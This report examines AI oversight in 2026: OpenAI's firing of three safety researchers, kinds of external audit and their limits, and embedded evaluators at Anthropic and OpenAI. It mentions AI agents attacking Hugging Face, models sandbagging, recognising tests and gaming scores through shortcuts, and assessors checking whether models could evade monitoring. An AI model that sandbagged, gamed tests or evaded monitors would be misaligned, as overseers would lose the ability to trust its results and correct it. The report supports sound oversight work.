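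New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section on employees. The state's general labour law is broader than California's in one respect, because it protects any employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected staff who report breaches of the AI Act. It also allows them to go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers only suspected breaches of EU law and is of little use to employees in San Francisco.

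None of the American laws described here lists independent evaluators such as METR among those to whom employees may report concerns. This gap became important in October, when OpenAI dismissed three people who had argued for more contact with outside researchers.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026 (date from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which conducted an outside investigation.

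The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. During the summer, Balesni and others at OpenAI argued that AI companies should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. Staff had relied on the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what the agents did to Hugging Face. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and removed company secrets before sharing it. METR later contracted Greenblatt to help with its investigation.

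On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later the company fired all three.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. The leaders also denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that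 OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak's post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says he was given a verbal explanation about how he communicated with METR, but no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being the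 source of the leak.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't describe without revealing more of the same information. Disappearing messages also make investigations harder, though Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley use them as a basic security precaution. But OpenAI has not publicly specified what the three shared or which policy they broke, and it had assigned or approved the work that two of them were doing with outsiders. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken employees.

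SB 53 might help them only in part. A safety researcher's warning to a superior can qualify for protection, and Balesni had raised his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. He would still have to show that the proposal concerned a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and that raising it contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt would not qualify by themselves.

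The dismissals affect other employees regardless of how such a case would end. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, and Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. These accounts come from one side of the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and saying less is the easiest way to avoid the same mistake.

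Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The rules could list approved channels and off-limits subjects, and promise written reasons for any punishment and an appeal to someone outside the management chain. OpenAI could adopt such rules without conceding anything about the three dismissals. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. All three researchers criticised the terms of those agreements, and thezvi warned that the firings might make the staff those assessors need to question even more reluctant to speak.

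## External audit: scope, access and independence

Assessors may discover that a company ignored its own release rules if they can question its staff, but even skilled assessors won't if they can only send questions to its model. People call both kinds of work outside testing, or even auditing, so anyone who hears that a company has passed needs to know what the assessors examined and whether they could report bad news without harming themselves.

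### Four kinds of assessment

A model evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under particular test conditions. In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to get past a system's safeguards. Reviewers of a risk report judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. An audit of conduct compares what a company did with criteria set in advance, such as its safety framework or a law.

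| Assessment | Question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What does this model do in these tests? | What it does elsewhere, and what the company's other models do |
| Red teaming | Can these attackers get past the safeguards? | Whether better attackers could |
| Review of a risk report | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | Whether the evidence is true and complete |
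| Audit of conduct | Did the company do what the criteria require? | Whether the criteria are strict enough |

METR tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release, and some people mistook this for an audit. METR later clarified that it wasn't one. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would influence the release. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further), and OpenAI released a more capable version than the one METR had tested.

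Outside review of a developer's tests can be the right choice even though it requires more trust in the developer than repeating them would. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so the company asked external reviewers to criticise its methods and results instead. It changed some of its methods in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. The reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own experiments.

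Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led from the research institute AVERI, use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. They describe four ways this happens:

- The assessors test the company's best-behaved model, while staff use a riskier one internally.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
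- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out as an agent, in many small steps.
- The company protects its public product well but its model weights badly, and a thief who steals the weights doesn't have to deal with the product's filters.

The scope of an audit would have mattered in July 2026. If assessors had tested every model OpenAI was selling at the time, they would still have missed the internal prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

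### What assessors can learn from each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for letting auditors see more than a model's answers. It distinguishes black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (everything inside the model, including its weights) and "outside-the-box" access (documents, data and other information about how the company built and uses the model).

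Assessors who can only query a model can prove that it is able to do something dangerous, since one working cyberattack is enough, but they can't prove that it is unable to, because there are too many possible requests to try. They also can't test the model separately from its filters. A company that knows the questions in advance can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

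**Fine-tuning and internal reasoning.** Assessors who can fine-tune a model can train away its refusals and see what it would do for someone who had stolen it. If they can read its written reasoning, they may notice that it is underperforming on purpose, although the reasoning may leave out what matters. The evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on a test, and it answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it had recognized the test as an alignment test. An assessor who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

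**Weights and training records.** With access to a model's weights, assessors can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also search its internal activity for knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. Training records can show whether the model was trained on the test questions. None of this would prove that a model is safe, because nobody can yet fully interpret what happens inside one.

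Documents and staff are the main sources of evidence about a company's conduct. Assessors can use them to find out who approved a release, whether anyone objected, and how many times the company repeated a test before it got the result it published. But documents can be incomplete, and staff may be afraid to speak. Even with a complete set of minutes, an assessor still needs to test the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, partly counters Casper and colleagues by defending black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it gives direct evidence of how a system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible. Black-box access is enough to expose a dangerous product, but a company that wants credit for being safe should have to provide more. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they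 had, since otherwise readers can't interpret a passing result.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues turn these differences into four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
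| 2, moderate | Months; some internal access to models, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
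| 4, very high | Continuous; also surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends the first of its four assurance levels for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When it was published in January 2026, it described the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at level 1, but acknowledges that people in some other industries wouldn't call such work an audit.

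The cost estimates are loose by the paper's own account, and those for level 4 can't be much better than guesses because nobody has done a level 4 audit. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that companies could hire as auditors. But the scale is useful even to someone who doubts the cost estimates. At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see, so a level 1 pass should do little to reassure anyone who mainly worries that the company is lying.

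### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand an attack, or that it does better or worse than another model.

The right test depends on the claim, largely because results vary with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. An evaluator comparing two models fairly should test both under the same conditions, while one measuring the most a model can do should give it the best harness and as large a token budget as a capable user would. In one set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.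 When that happens, OpenAI wants evaluators to report the result as a lower bound on the model's ability rather than a limit.

The playbook also recommends that evaluators check for problems that distort scores. A model may refuse the task, deliberately do badly, know the answers from its training, or get credit through a shortcut. The task may also be impossible. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. When METR stopped counting successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six hours.

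This is good technical advice, and following it would make evaluators' results easier to interpret. But OpenAI doesn't say how to evaluate misalignment, or a model's tendency to misbehave, which is what people most wanted to know about after that summer's incidents. Its list of things to report also omits who paid for the evaluation and who approved the text. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This is helpful, because developers know how to get the most out of their models, as long as evaluators remain free to go further. Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors should choose their own methods and criteria for success.

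Audits of conduct need criteria too. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. An audit against those criteria will be only as demanding as the criteria themselves, so it matters how much the audited companies influence them.

### Who selects, pays, publishes and hires

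Developers mostly choose their own assessors and decide how much time they have. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to judge when that is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days but was given only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and disclosed the shortage, and an evaluator can do little more without risking the job.

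*Payment.* OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the results, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its work, but it disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Other business with the same client can be a stronger incentive. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, also earned millions from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud. NPR reported that Accenture, which is to provide embedded evaluators at Anthropic, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

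Rules in other industries may treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. Frontier auditors would struggle to meet such a limit. A firm that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same amount from each, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. It would probably need other work, which it couldn't safely take from the same developers.

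The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause it quoted doesn't limit refusals to those grounds. The excerpts also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An assessor whose findings led OpenAI to cancel a release might therefore need its permission to tell anyone about them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a better arrangement, in which the company may correct factual errors and have its objections recorded but can't change the conclusions.

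Researchers who test only public products can avoid such contracts, but they have much less access. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog, reported that speakers at a 2024 workshop also wanted legal protection for outside evaluators.

An assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. One who used to work there may still own shares that they can't yet sell. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. They would still let recent employees contribute to narrow technical parts of an audit, because there are so few experts.

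### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years, and the rest kept the old one.

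| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

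Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The drop was similar within firms that audited plants under both systems, so the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

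Under the old system, a pass was almost no evidence that a plant was complying with the law. A research summary by Duflo and colleagues reports that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually were. Suppose these figures describe the same 100 plants, and all seven that failed were over the limit. Then 52 of the 93 plants that passed, or 56%, were also over it. Learning that a plant had passed should therefore have lowered the estimated probability that it was breaking the law only from 59% to 56%.

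The old system had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who lied. These rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors.

### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. They also tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, since a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the audits, and an auditor selected by the plant would still benefit from a reputation for leniency even if somebody did check them.

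The lesson about price probably applies best. Plants had been paying auditors less than an honest audit cost, so the auditors presumably skipped some measurements. An AI company that allows four days for work that needs 20 creates a similar problem, even if the assessor is honest and well paid. A fixed fee from a central pool should come with a minimum amount of time for the assessment.

Random assignment is harder because perhaps only a few teams can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. But even with only two qualified teams, the company could not pick the more lenient one if an independent body made the choice.

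Repeat measurements would also be less informative for AI than in Gujarat, where engineers could return within a couple of weeks and measure the same chemicals at the same place. A second team of AI auditors could rerun the first team's tests on a stored copy of the model and catch false reporting, but it would miss any danger that the tests weren't designed to find.

Two other differences may matter more. Gujarat's auditors could measure a plant's emissions with ordinary equipment, whereas AI auditors depend on the developer for access, even if somebody else pays them. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters, sometimes by having their electricity cut off. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. If nobody with power acts on an AI company's audits, making the audits more honest might not make the company any safer.

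### Who funds evaluations

Outside evaluation was still a small sector in 2026. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal, which leaves about 166 that were not. The same outside evaluators work with different developers, and some get money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of the visible funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

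Philanthropic funding avoids direct dependence on developers, but it can leave an organisation dependent on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving under October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch AI mainly measures AI progress and doesn't audit companies, but evaluators that rely on donations could be just as exposed if a large donor changed its priorities.

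In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund to which each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The sums seem adequate, since by Brundage and colleagues' estimates even $10 million could pay for up to ten level 2 audits.

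The fund would share the two features of the Gujarat reform that mattered most to auditors' income: who chooses the auditor and who pays. It would still need repeat checks and guaranteed access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies concerned, could provide the initial money. If contributions stayed voluntary, those companies could threaten to stop paying after a harsh report, so the fund would be much safer if they committed their money several years in advance.

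### Objections to relying on audits

Many evaluators admit that their methods are immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that testing groups of agents is "a mess". Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. These problems seriously limit how well a model evaluation can show that a system is safe. They matter much less for audits of conduct, because an auditor doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to establish that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

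Few people are qualified to do the work, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of them. A lead auditor can hire specialists for each part of an audit, and governments can supply some expertise. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which is trying to develop common methods. But training new auditors takes time, so if the law required deep audits of every developer tomorrow, many of the audits would probably be superficial.

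A superficial audit might be worse than none, because people would rely on it. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call an expectations gap, in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. They propose that every audit report state its assurance level and what would invalidate it, such as a change to the model. This would help regulators and large customers, but the public may still hear only that a company passed, since its advertising is unlikely to explain the audit's limits.

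Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, since an auditor with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it. One system for protecting both sides' secrets has been tested with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small models that weren't in commercial use. For the most sensitive material, it is simpler for auditors to work on the company's premises, using its computers, as buyers' advisers sometimes do before a merger. This makes leaks less likely but also lets the company see more of what the auditors are looking for.

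## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, six METR employees have had office space, company laptops and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such evaluators in an essay the month before, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations, on 16 November.

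Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators see much more than they could by testing a model for a few days. The two companies differ in how freely evaluators can investigate and in what evaluators may tell the public.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement may matter as much as the laptops, because someone new to a company needs insiders to explain which documents are important, and employees who aren't sure what they are allowed to say will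 probably say little.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' internal architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

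Accounts differ on whether METR can see this material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, describes it as information that Anthropic may redact, and so does UA.News. The later Reuters version calls it "off limits". The difference matters most for architecture. Evaluators who can read about a model's design but not publish it can still use it, for instance to judge whether the model's written reasoning is a good guide to what the model is doing. If they can't see the design, they have to rely on what Anthropic tells them.

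METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
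- In the highest tier, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. It is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and talking to others, including Hugging Face. Until those partners have more access and freedom to publish, readers should treat their reports much like any other assessment that the developer had to approve.

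Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. METR's daily work resembles the examiners' more than its authority does. Bank examiners work for a government and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. If METR finds something alarming, its main power is to publish its findings.

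### How the right to publish came about

Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Some conflict is probably unavoidable, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a discovery that halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable model would interest a company's rivals as well as anyone trying to estimate when a dangerous model will arrive.

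On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow outside evaluators private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews make it easier for staff to criticise their managers, and timely publication keeps a company from delaying findings until the model in question is obsolete.

METR had worked out some of these rules in its earlier reviews. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it followed up the company's arguments by obtaining more non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR also gave readers an outside opinion on the redactions, finding that Anthropic's public reasons justified them on balance and that the published version marked them accurately.

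METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its two reviews differed. It also promised to update its review if the public version changed in a way that materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could publish a different text from the one it showed the assessor.

The right to publish matters little if assessors only use it to agree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) said it did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, so Anthropic had at least accepted an unfavourable review before the embedded programme began. METR opened its report on four companies with a standard statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

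METR had less freedom in a pilot at OpenAI in July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to use devices that never left the premises, and both organizations agreed to publish only a broad summary and not to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

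OpenAI gives each assessor a separate task and the access it thinks the task requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces much of the announcement and of Apollo Research's terms.

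The assignments refer to checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training, and to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success, which can teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Length and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data; records of changes to training; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months; two public reports |
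| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing what happens inside models | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some for the public |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Relevant checkpoints, records of what the models did in training and tests, and monitoring records | A first phase, covering that run only |
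| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, some unreleased; the tests and their results; documents supporting OpenAI's safety arguments | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 |

OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. It will test four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The last claim affects how far the others can be trusted, because if a model could plan sabotage without revealing it in its reasoning, a lack of known attempts during internal use might mean only that nobody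 had noticed them.

Apollo can't publish a claim based only on what an employee says. It must either establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo might verify this from a gap in the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a fact, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

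The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the testimony it would least want published. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a useful protection, though if OpenAI refused several times, readers would know only that something had been left out.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce seems to have less freedom, as Zvi reports that it won't be able to share its results about internal-only models with the public. This is a serious restriction because some of the most dangerous behaviour in 2026 came from a model OpenAI never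 meant to release.

Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but as Zvi points out, a team that reports mainly to the developer's researchers is closer to a contractor. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### The two programmes side by side

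| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, with exceptions for customer data, privileged material and architecture | Selected models, records and tools for each task |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
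| Internal messages | Probably, if the risk teams' tools include them | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system, according to critics |
| Who sets the questions | METR, within the subjects of risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each assessor agree a scope; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Right to publish | Yes, without approval | Apollo will publish two reports, but needs attestation or independent proof for what staff say; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
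| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The contrast is clearest for METR, which works with both companies. At Anthropic, its staff can follow a problem from one part of the company to another. At OpenAI, they would have to negotiate access to an earlier training run if they suspected it had caused misbehaviour they found in the selected one.

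OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of this, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She presumably meant Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI offers researchers "who can provide context" only in its descriptions of their work.

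Even Apollo's contact with staff is limited. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee would therefore have to reveal a safety concern to the company to discuss it with the assessor. That would put off many people, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor had access to OpenAI's Slack, where they could see what employees tell each other. She thought employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

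The three dismissed researchers also regard the announcement as a retreat from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at the company he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He recalled asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and said nobody had a good answer. The three researchers have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but anyone can check their main complaint by comparing the terms with the promise.

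Zvi also objects that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might discover that a model could evade monitoring but never ask whether managers had ignored a warning about it. The warnings before the Hugging Face attack make this gap significant, since OpenAI's failures that summer included staff decisions as well as model behaviour.

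OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work there, described the access as deep and said it covered the most sensitive tools and models needed to assess the key safety claims.

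She may be right about the depth of the access, since a researcher who can examine checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run can learn things that most employees of most AI companies could not. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague who has a concern. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the difference either, because Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier.

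I think OpenAI has not yet kept the promise but still might. Its announcement described a first phase and linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, without mentioning Altman's promise. Zvi took the omission as a sign of retreat, but it is weak evidence by itself. He and Nathan Calvin, another critic of the terms, also welcomed the collaborations as a possible first step. Better evidence will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin an assessment with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

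### How METR measured the pace of research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Such a speedup matters because dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone is prepared for them. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, each AI system would build its successor without human help.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, under different redaction rules.

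Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, within a wide scope agreed in advance that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld other relevant information as too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis.

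The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before it).

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about two years' progress at the old rate in one year.

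METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, as it should be, because the interval reflects only how scattered the scores are, and the index could also be measuring the wrong thing. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. METR also gave reasons why it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

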